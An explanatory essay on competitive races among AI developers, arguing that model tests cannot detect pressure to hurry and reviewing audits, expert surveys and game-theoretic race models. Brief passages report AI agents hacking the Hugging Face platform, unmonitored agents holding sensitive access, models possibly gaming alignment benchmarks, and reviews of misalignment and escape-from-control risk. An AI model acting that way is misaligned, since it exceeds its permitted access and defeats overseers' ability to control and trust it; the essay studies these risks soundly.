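# Competitive races among AI developers as a risk that model testing cannot detect

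## What is an AI race, and what does testing a model measure?

An AI race is a competition among companies or states to build the most capable artificial intelligence, in which being first is so valuable that competitors sacrifice safety for speed. The companies involved are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A developer might prefer to spend another three months checking a new model but skip the extra checks because a rival won't wait.

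Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over three anonymous rounds, in which they could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. "Competitive dynamics", the study's label for racing, tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. On average, the experts estimated a 16.6 percent chance that racing would cause catastrophic harm by late 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are. "Catastrophic" covers very different disasters, since it means something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. In a second scenario, with practical countermeasures in place, the estimate for racing was no higher than 10 percent, while five other risks stayed above that level.

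### What makes a competition a race

Firms often compete without endangering anyone. When two supermarkets in a town compete on price, the one that comes second still sells groceries. Competition becomes a race only if two further conditions are met.

One is a large reward for being first. The EA Forum's *AI race*, an encyclopedia entry from the effective altruism community, describes a "winner-take-all" structure, in which the first team to develop a technology gets all or most of its benefits because feedback loops magnify them. (Some writers use "AI race" only for military rivalry, but here it includes commercial rivalry.) In AI, the loop that worries people most is automated research. A system good enough to do AI research could help build its own successor, which might turn a small lead over the next competitor into a large one.

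It isn't clear that the AI market will have a single winner. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, OpenAI and Anthropic were each worth more than a trillion dollars in November 2026, so the market did not appear to have one then. But if a company's managers believe the market will go to whoever gets there first, they have a reason to hurry, whether or not they are right.

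The other condition is a trade-off between speed and safety. In a simple mathematical model from *To regulate or not* (2019), a developer that follows safety procedures uses resources that a careless one saves, and it also works more slowly. If the careful developer needs *W* rounds of work to finish, the careless one needs only *W*/*s*, where *s* > 1 is its speed relative to the careful one. If *W* is 100 and *s* is 1.25, the careless developer finishes in 80 rounds.

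Racing is harmful because speed trades off against safety. If the safest way to build a system were also the fastest, competition would push developers toward safety. Some safety work comes close to this, because customers want a model that follows instructions and doesn't make things up. The trade-off applies to work that no customer pays for, such as a long test before release or a delay while researchers investigate a strange result.

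### Who is competing, and how close they are

Five American companies matter most as of December 2026. Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, and Google makes Gemini. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has a newer line called Muse. The main Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen) and Z.ai (GLM).

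The leading developers' models are close in capability. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scored answers, into a single capabilities index. In October 2026, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI both scored 169 and Google's scored 166, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. According to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the index a month later. Parekh gives both a score of about 174. The top score had risen by about 20 points in a year, so Google's three-point deficit in October was roughly two months of progress.

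The order is different on Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In the ranking for the third week of November, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Google held the first three places, Meta came fourth and Claude Fable 5.2 seventh. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was 22nd, but it trailed the leader by only 39 points. Under the usual formula for such ratings, that means the leader would win about 56 of every 100 votes between the two. Arena measures which answers users prefer, which is not the same as what a model can do.

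Both rankings cover only public models. Parekh notes that, by OpenAI's own figures, the company has an unreleased model that predicts text better than any it sells. Outsiders therefore cannot be sure who leads or by how much.

Estimates of China's distance from the front vary more:

- Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14.
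- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind.
- The German broadcaster DW (2026) wrote of "just a few months".
- Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November of a gap of up to nine months.
- The state-run newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), put the difference in performance at about 3 percent.

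The last figure can be consistent with the others because, when the whole field is improving quickly, a gap of a few percent in score can mean a lag of most of a year. DeepSeek's V3.2 model scored 144.6 on Epoch AI's index when it was released in December 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152 ten days later, a difference of 5 percent. Yet OpenAI's o3 had already scored higher than V3.2 in April, more than seven months earlier.

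The number of months may also be the wrong thing to ask about. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that part of China's capability comes from the United States, for instance through smuggled chips and through distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. They would rather ask how wide the gap would be if American companies slowed down. A competitor that learns partly from the leader might also slow down, at least somewhat, but we can't infer how much from today's gap.

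Competitors also differ in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and, much less certainly, that Grok 4 (2025) took 5 × 10²⁶. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, but DeepSeek-V3, which came out about two years after GPT-4, scored higher with about a sixth of the compute.

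### What a test of a model measures

A model evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, or tends to do, under set conditions. The comparisons above rest on evaluations of general ability. Developers also test models for specific dangers, of which biological weapons are the simplest example.

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model would help somebody make such a weapon. Testers can ask the model questions that a working virologist would have to answer. They can also give the model to one group of novices and only a search engine to another, set both groups a harmless task that requires similar skills, and compare how far they get. The second method is slower and more expensive, but it more directly measures what the company wants to know, because a model can know many correct facts and still be little use to a beginner in a laboratory.

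Before testing, the company sets a capability threshold, which is a level of measured ability that requires extra safeguards or a halt. For example, the threshold might be the ability to help a novice do what normally takes a trained biologist. If the model stays below the threshold, the company releases it with its ordinary protections. If not, the company must add stronger safeguards before release. These could be filters that block dangerous requests, or tighter security to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. The company lists the safeguards required at each threshold in a published policy called its safety framework. Laws can also set thresholds.

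The danger in the example is real. In September 2026 Anthropic described users in unnamed countries who had tried to use Claude for research that could help build bioweapons, as Connor Martin recounts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

An evaluation measures how one model performs with the instructions, tools and time that the testers gave it, and the score may change if those do. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of what a model can do than a high one, because a model that failed might have succeeded with better instructions or more time. Even a perfect test would measure only the model, so its score would not reflect a rival developer's plan to release next month.

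### Accident, misuse and structure

The usual way of sorting AI risks also leaves out competition between developers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that people commonly divide the risks into accidents and misuse. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits something. In misuse, a person uses a working system to do harm, for example by faking a video of a politician. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, where a machine fails or a user acts maliciously.

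Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a third kind, structural risk, which arises from the incentives and relations among actors. Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War, which worked as designed and which nobody misused. Mobilization ran on interlocking timetables, so a government that hesitated in a crisis risked being too late. On one reading, which historians still debate, this pressure helped cause a war that many of those involved saw as defensive.

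A more careful engineer might prevent an accident, and a would-be attacker cannot misuse a system without access to it. Structural risk differs from these two because replacing one actor leaves the danger about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking which event set it off.

They also distinguish two directions of influence. AI can change the structure, for instance by making it easier to find an enemy's hidden nuclear missiles, which would give a nervous government a reason to strike first. The structure can also change how people build AI. Their example is the Uber self-driving car that killed a person in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers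 had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' vehicles, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

The Uber case illustrates how competitive pressure can create a physical hazard, though the account doesn't describe anyone there as pursuing a winner-take-all prize, and employees' fear of losing their jobs had some of the same effect as rivalry. A test of the vision system would have missed the problem because the system had detected the victim.

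Racing belongs in this third class, mostly in the second direction. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later commentary on the idea, points out that the class has vague edges and overlaps with the other two. The Uber crash was an accident with a structural cause, and a race between AI developers could likewise end in an accident, or in misuse of a model whose safeguards came too late. Structure is best thought of as a kind of cause that can contribute to several kinds of harm.

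Two concepts from economics explain why the pressure is hard to resist. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that produced it. The psychologist Joshua Greene described one when he told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from technology, that a team cutting corners on safety puts its private good above the public's. In a collective-action problem, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better individually by going ahead. The two combine in the races that *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) describes, where actors rush out a risky technology because they know that a competitor may otherwise deploy it first and take the benefits.

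Corner-cutting is sometimes selfish, as Greene says, but selfishness can't be the whole explanation, because people inside the companies describe the same trap and want a way out of it. Martin attributes the companies' September 2026 calls for slower development to a "prisoner's dilemma" in which no company wants to slow down without some assurance that the others won't take advantage. Two months earlier, 1,171 employees of frontier developers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development.

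## Why can a test of a model not detect the pressure to hurry?

The argument that even a perfect test would miss racing has four steps:

1. A model evaluation takes a trained model, meaning a fixed set of weights, as its object.
2. The same weights, tested in the same way, give the same results whether the developer's nearest rival is two weeks behind or two years behind (apart from some randomness in the model's answers).
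3. The pressure to hurry is very different in those two cases. A company with a two-year lead can spend another three months on checks and still be first, and a company with a two-week lead can't.
4. So the results carry no information about the pressure.

Saeri and colleagues made a similar distinction in their survey, asking experts about "dangerous capabilities", such as skill at deception or weapons design, separately from competitive dynamics. The experts put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at 21.5 percent, somewhat higher than for racing. A model test can address dangerous capabilities, but competitive dynamics, as Saeri and colleagues define it, is something developers and states do.

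### Where the argument goes too far

The last step is a little too strong. The premises hold the weights fixed, but hurry can change the weights. A rushed company may train a sloppier model, which may then do worse on a test. What the premises establish is that pressure affects the result only through the model and the way testers examine it. For a given test,

Pr(result | weights, pressure) = Pr(result | weights).

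Someone who knows a model's weights can't predict its test result any better by also learning how much pressure its developer was under to hurry. But someone who sees only the result might still learn a little about that pressure.

A test result may reveal little about whether a company is rushing. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that rushed companies' models fail a certain safety check 10 percent of the time and other companies' models fail it 5 percent of the time. If you start with even odds that a company is rushing, a failure should raise your estimate from 50 to 67 percent, but a pass should lower it only to about 49 percent. Outsiders will mostly see passes, because a company can fix a failure before release.

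Comparing many developers' models is more informative than testing one. Epoch AI's index, for example, shows how short the leaders' lead over Google is, and a short lead is one factor in the pressure to hurry. The other factors are how much a company would gain by being first and what its managers believe about their rivals, which no benchmark measures. A small lead might cause little hurry in a market where several companies can succeed.

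### How hurry raises risk without changing the score

Testing time is an obvious thing for a company in a hurry to cut. Suppose a model has one dangerous flaw, and each week of testing has a 10 percent chance of exposing it. Ten weeks of testing would find the flaw about 65 percent of the time, but two weeks would find it only 19 percent of the time. A company that tests for two weeks is therefore much more likely to report that it found nothing, so hurrying can make the results look better. A reader who knew how long the testers had could correct for this, but the length of the test is a fact about the company rather than the model.

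Pressure can also weaken the safeguards on the next model. A test covers only the model and protections that exist when it is run. It can't show whether managers will keep a filter that annoys customers, or hire enough people to monitor the model's successor. Companies can revise their promises too. As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic has dropped its commitment to slow or stop on its own when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. The same Claude model would have scored the same before and after the change.

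Finally, a company in a hurry may release more models. If each release has a probability *p* of causing a serious failure, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* releases is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Let *p* be 1 percent:

| Releases in a year | Chance of at least one serious failure |
|---|---|
| 20 | about 18 percent |
| 60 | about 45 percent |

All 60 models met the same standard as the 20. To get the yearly risk back down to 18 percent, the company would have to cut the risk of each release to about a third of one percent. A safety framework that covers only whether each model is acceptable will not require this.

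The figures in the table are illustrative and assume that models fail independently. Releases from one company share data and training methods, so their failures are probably correlated. In the extreme case, where either all the models fail or none do, the chance of a failure stays at 1 percent however many models the company releases. The true chance should lie somewhere between 1 percent and the figures in the table.

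Frequent releases might also be smaller. If a company splits the same year's progress into 60 releases instead of 20, and each is a third as risky, the total risk barely changes, and engineers may find problems sooner. The number of releases is therefore not a good measure of danger on its own. But total risk could still rise if the company also makes more progress in the year, or if hurry makes each release riskier. If each release has a 2 percent chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one in 60 releases is 70 percent.

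### What an audit of a company can find

An audit of the company could still detect the pressure, because auditors read records and interview staff as well as examining models. They could check whether the number of weeks between the end of training and release falls when a rival announces a launch. They could also ask how often managers overruled warnings from safety staff, or how much of its AI agents' internal work the company monitors.

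METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has done some of this at Anthropic. It started with Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers the company's arrangements as well as its models, including how it monitors internal use and reviews a model before staff can use it. The disclosures included a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, a topic listed in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

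In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument about misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. They worked only from the internal version of the company's report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and described the review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing.

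Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report far from adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After reading examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

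A test of Claude could not have produced that last finding, because it concerns what people and software do *around* Claude. But the finding doesn't show that competition was the cause, since monitoring can also be weak because it is technically hard or because nobody thought of a particular gap. To attribute weak monitoring to racing, an auditor would need to make a comparison, perhaps between the same company before and after a rival caught up, or between companies with different leads. Comparisons between companies may be feasible, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), although it examined the danger of agents escaping control rather than hurry.

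According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October studying the pace of work. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 times or three times would not have surprised them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they had benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models themselves.

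Private documents also mattered here. Brinsa notes that Anthropic wrote publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, it conceded that the speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR's staff, who had access to that version and other internal data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

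Fast progress doesn't prove that there is a race, since a company with no competitors might also speed up once AI could do some of its research. The redactions are more direct evidence of rivalry. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, explaining that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". A company with no rivals wouldn't have that concern. The evaluators could therefore see signs of competition, but competition also limited what they could share with others.

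SE Gyges, a newsletter writer, has very little trust in audits like these. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, close social ties to the people it assesses and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The point about authority is correct, and it applies even to the employee-like access for METR that Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Still, Anthropic let METR publish an October review that found the company's evidence inadequate, which suggests that such reviews aren't only for show. An auditor without legal powers can find real problems but may never see the ones a company chooses to hide.

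Audits also depend on model tests. In an earlier review, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument rested partly on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's reviewers would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but they accepted it partly because their own tests indicated that the model wasn't capable enough.

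AI stocks fell in the week after the September calls for a slowdown, as Martin noted in his analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. Share prices move for many reasons, but a fall like that gives managers a rough idea of what slowing down would cost them.

### Can better tests reduce the pressure?

Someone who accepts all this could still argue that a test can relieve the pressure to hurry without measuring it. If every developer saw convincing evidence that the next model would be dangerous, each would have less reason to build it first and less reason to fear that the others would.

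The evidence has to be shared, because a company that discovers a danger privately still has to worry about a rival that doesn't know about it or doesn't believe it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that detailed public evidence would create common knowledge between companies, so that each has the evidence and knows that the others have it too. She writes that private exchange between competitors is socially and legally difficult, so researchers learn about each other's safety work mostly from what companies publish.

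Events in September 2026 partly support the idea. Within a day of Amodei's essay calling for slower development, leaders at OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI had agreed with him. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic also reported slowing their reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, to improve safety. But test scores don't seem to have been the main cause. Martin attributes the alarm to OpenAI agents' hack of the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, attempts to misuse Claude, and a growing number of warnings from scientists. So evidence of danger can lead several competitors at once to at least make statements and some adjustments, but much of the evidence here came from outside planned evaluations.

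Better tests might help more. Cotra argues that it is currently hard to tell whether a good score on an alignment benchmark means that a model is safe or that training has taught it to game the benchmark. She also thinks that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify, and would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence than check existing claims.

In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) is pessimistic about restraint while the public can't see what happens at the frontier. He believes competition makes every frontier company underinvest in safety, though this is a former insider's opinion rather than a measurement. Testing successive models could partly show some of what he wants companies to disclose, such as the pace of their capability gains, but learning about near-misses and progress toward self-improving AI would require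 reports from inside the companies.

A test that finds a real danger may therefore ease a race by changing what the competitors believe, but it won't show how hard they are pushing each other to hurry. Inquiries into companies and markets can reveal part of that pressure if investigators can see the records and compare them across companies or over time.

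## Why might developers who all want safety still cut it?

Suppose developers A and B both want AI to be safe. Each can be careful, doing all the safety work it thinks necessary before release, or it can hurry. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, has two standard games in which both players may hurry even though both would rather be careful together than hurry together.

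### Two games with the same choices

In the tables below, higher numbers are better and A's payoff comes first. This is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A hurries** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by hurrying and 3 by being careful. If B hurries, A gets 2 by hurrying and 1 by being careful. So A does better by hurrying whatever B does, and the same goes for B. Both therefore hurry and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if both were careful.

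The other game is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone:

| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A hurries** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Swapping the 3s and 4s makes hurrying past a careful rival worse than being careful together. A now wants to be careful if B is careful and to hurry if B hurries. Both players being careful and both hurrying are Nash equilibria, meaning neither player can gain by changing its choice alone. With these numbers, A should be careful if it thinks B is more than 50 percent likely to be careful.

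The two games need different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma, A would break an agreement even if it were certain that B would keep it, so the payoffs have to change, for example through a fine for whoever hurries. In a stag hunt, A would keep the agreement if it were sure that B would too, and an inspection that both sides trust might provide that assurance. People often confuse the two games, and the "prisoner's dilemma" that Connor Martin described is a stag hunt if assurance is all that the AI companies lack.

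*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five factors that make cooperation on safety more likely. Four are payoffs in these tables: a large shared gain if everyone is careful, a small loss for a developer that is careful while the other hurries, a small gain for one that hurries while the other is careful, and a large shared loss if everyone hurries. The fifth is trust, which here is A's estimate of the chance that B will be careful.

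Which game describes the AI race may depend on how dangerous AI is. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, argues this using a simple model in which two sides each decide whether to build a superintelligent AI or pause. If neither builds, both get 0. If the first side to build keeps control of its AI, it gains *W* and the other side loses *W*. With probability *q*, the builder loses control and both sides suffer a harm *H*. If both build, each has an even chance of being first.

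A side that builds alone can expect (1 − *q*)*W* − *qH*. That is better than mutual pausing only if it is above zero, which means

*q* < *W* / (*W* + *H*).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below this line and a stag hunt above it. The line is at 10 percent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 1 percent if disaster is 99 times as bad. The post points out that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more.

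Not everyone would accept those ratios. One reader replied that building superintelligence quickly might be worth a great deal to someone who would otherwise die of old age. If winning is as good as disaster is bad, the threshold rises to 50 percent.

A risk just above the line doesn't help much either. In this model, A does better by pausing only if A thinks the chance that B will pause is higher than (1 − *q*)*W*/(*qH*). The lower the risk, the surer A has to be of B. With *H* nine times *W*, A has to be about 90 percent sure if the risk is 11 percent, but only about 44 percent sure if it is 20 percent.

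### How a small lead limits safety

Real developers choose how careful to be, and not just whether to be careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model of that choice for any number of teams. It has five parts:

- **Capability (*c*)** is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- **Safety (*s*)** is the level of precaution that a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
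- **Score** is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. Precautions therefore cost speed, one for one.
- **Disaster** has a probability of 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- **Enmity (*e*)** is how much worse a team finds a rival's safe victory than its own. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster.

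The variable *e* measures how much a team minds a rival winning, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). No team prefers a disaster to any other outcome.

Now suppose that every team knows every team's capability. The leader is ahead of the second team by *D* and chooses safety *s*. If the second team lets the leader win, it gets 1 − *e* with probability *s*, so it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). To win instead, it must beat the leader's score. Since its capability is lower by *D*, its safety has to be slightly below *s* − *D*, and it can then expect a payoff of about *s* − *D*. Undercutting the leader pays if

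*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of at most *D*/*e* (or 1, if *D*/*e* is greater than 1). Any higher level gives the second team an incentive to take more risk and win.

If enmity is 0.5, a leader with a lead of 0.4 can choose safety of 0.8, which leaves a 20 percent chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.1, it can choose only 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster to 80 percent. If it kept its safety at 0.8 with the smaller lead, the second team could win with safety of just under 0.7 and raise its own expected payoff from 0.4 to almost 0.7.

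Both teams end up worse off as a result. At a lead of 0.1, the leader can expect 0.2 and the second team 0.1. If both had taken full precautions, the leader would still have won, and they would have got 1 and 0.5. But that outcome isn't stable, because the second team could then win by dropping its safety to just under 0.9, and winning that way is worth much more to it than 0.5.

Extra teams make matters worse, since the best two are likely to be closer together. With *n* teams, the average lead is μ/(*n* + 1), so if μ is 1, the lead averages a third with two teams and a sixth with five.

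The size of μ matters in its own right. When it is large, teams differ a lot in skill compared with the speed they can gain by giving up safety, so skill usually decides the race. When it is small, taking risks matters more. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived give these chances of disaster at an enmity of 0.5:

| Importance of skill (μ) | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67 percent | 83 percent |
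| 1 | 42 percent | 67 percent |
| 2 | 23 percent | 45 percent |

More teams are not always worse. If each team knows only its own capability, and skill matters a great deal, extra teams make the race *safer*. With μ = 5 and the same enmity, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams cut safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. (What the teams know about one another also changes the risk when their number stays the same.)

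How much skill matters depends on the technology, so developers can't do much about it. Enmity may be easier to change. With two teams and μ = 1, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 67 to 42 percent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies their model to companies in an argument about sharing the winner's profits. If the losers get part of the prize, a rival's victory hurts them less, which amounts to lower enmity.

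We can't estimate today's risk from these numbers, because nobody knows whether Google's gap of about two months in October was a lead of 0.4 or of 0.01 in the model's units. The reasoning still applies, though. Even a leader that would rather be careful has to worry about how tempted the next competitor is to undercut it.

### Why more firms put more into speed

In the Armstrong model, teams trade safety for speed, but their resources are not limited. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), adds that limit. Firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people, and each divides its limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first, while safety delays AGI but lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe, which the paper calls "doom".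 The researchers assume that being first is enormously valuable and that doom would hurt every firm, whichever one caused it, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work.

If the same total resources are divided among more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. In a simple model, each firm's chance of being first equals its share of all the effort put into speed. A firm with no competitors gains nothing by speeding up, because it is already certain to be first. If one of two equal firms puts 10 percent more effort into speed, its chance of winning rises by about a twentieth, from 50 to 52.4 percent. For one of five equal firms, the chance rises by about a thirteenth, from 20 to 21.6 percent. The same sacrifice of safety therefore brings a larger proportional gain when a firm has more competitors.

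Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms above which the expected value of building AGI, for the firm that does it, turns from positive to negative. The firms race anyway. This can be rational, because a firm that stays out would still be hit by doom if a rival caused it. In Dziuda's words, firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Take an invented example in which the prize is worth 10, every firm loses 20 if doom occurs, and there is a 40 percent chance of doom if anybody builds AGI. A firm on its own would stop, because building AGI is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. But if a rival will go ahead regardless, the firm can expect −8 by staying out. If it joins in and has an even chance of winning, it can expect 0.5 × 6 − 8 = −5, so it does better by racing.

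The pressure to keep up with competitors could explain how executives can warn the public about AI while spending billions on it. According to UChicago Harris, it could also explain why some of them ask for regulation, since a rule that binds every firm relieves each one of that pressure.

The paper tests four remedies, each of which can help in some circumstances:

- Mergers leave fewer firms, so less of the industry's budget goes into speed.
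- Limits on resources such as computing power always delay AGI, but they make it safer only above the critical number of firms. Below that number, firms with more resources spend enough of the extra on safety to lower the risk, so a limit can backfire.
- A firm that can credibly commit to a slower, safer approach may induce its competitors to slow down too.
- A public project that puts safety ahead of speed offers a less dangerous route to AGI and encourages private firms to be more cautious.

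The case for mergers looks stronger in the model than in practice, where having fewer firms would also raise prices and concentrate power. The third remedy depends on how competitors respond, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) has a less reassuring result. In Gan's model, if one of three equal labs slows down slightly, the others slow down only if the prize is more than three times what each lab is worth without it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

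In Gan's model, labs divide their computing power among customers, safety research and research on more capable models. Risk rises with capability and falls as safety researchers learn more. Gan took the starting figures from an outside scenario in which three racing labs need 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outdoes human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. If every lab instead followed a single pace set to maximize their joint payoff, the same progress would take 69 months and the risk would be about 6 percent. These figures describe a scenario and are not predictions, but the gap between them suggests how far competing labs could end up from what they would choose together.

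In Gan's model, two forces push the labs away from that joint choice. The labs compete for the prize, and each ignores the danger its own speed creates for the other two. The risk would fall from 75 to 12 percent if the prize no longer depended on speed, and to 33 percent if the contest continued but each lab took full account of the danger its own research creates. Because the two forces multiply each other's effects, there is no single correct way to divide the excess risk between them. Gan averages over the two orders in which the forces can be removed and attributes 65 percent of the excess risk to the contest, or 44 percent in a version where the starting risk is 25 percent.

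More labs also mean more danger in Gan's model. With two labs, 11 percent of their compute goes into capability research. With three, it is 50 percent, and with four, 95 percent, the most the model allows. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53 to 75 to 81 percent. Unlike the firms that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe, Gan's labs keep their own compute when a new one arrives, so the result doesn't depend on splitting a fixed budget. It does partly depend on the assumption that the labs split a fixed amount of danger among them. When each new lab brings its own danger instead, labs don't necessarily race harder as their number grows. Total risk still rose with the number of labs in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

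### When the assumptions fail

In all these models, whoever comes first gets a big prize. Askell and colleagues concede that this may be wrong for AI, because a company that enters later can build on the leader's research, learn what customers want and find out what regulators will allow. If coming second is nearly as good as winning, then *e* is close to zero, and almost any lead in the Armstrong model is enough for full safety. The risk also falls in Gan's model when a head start matters less. If a head start does half as much to decide who gets the prize, three labs take 29 months and the risk is 49 percent. Even if a head start has no effect on who gets the prize, the risk is 12 percent, twice what it would be under the common rule, because each lab still ignores the danger to the others.

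However, the pressure to hurry doesn't necessarily end when one company wins. Askell and colleagues point out that companies might compete indefinitely to stay ahead, and would still have a reason to hurry, especially if the gaps between them were small.

If there are several winners, it also matters what precautions more than one developer takes. The philosophy teacher considers this possibility in a reply to a reader. If the loser's AI can also get out of control, a side that joins the race adds a second source of disaster. Above some level of danger, pausing becomes the best choice whatever the other side does, so there is no longer a dilemma.

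Making an ordinary product safer doesn't always slow its development. Askell and colleagues list the usual reasons companies make products safe: customers pay less for a product they think is dangerous, and accidents lead to lawsuits, lost reputation and stricter rules. These reasons are weaker when customers can't judge the product, as with a complex AI model, or when it harms people other than the customers.

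The result changes much if only some precautions slow a team down. Suppose that the first half of safety in the Armstrong model did not reduce speed, perhaps because customers demanded it. The second team would gain nothing by going below 0.5, so a leader with a lead of 0.1 could keep safety at 0.6 instead of 0.2. The formula *D*/*e* would no longer hold, and the teams would compete only by cutting the precautions that slow them down.

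When safety research becomes more productive, developers can respond by going faster, which offsets some of the benefit. In Gan's model, a 25 percent increase in what developers learn from safety research would cut the risk from 75 to 63 percent if they kept the same pace. But they speed up, so the risk falls only to 66 percent.

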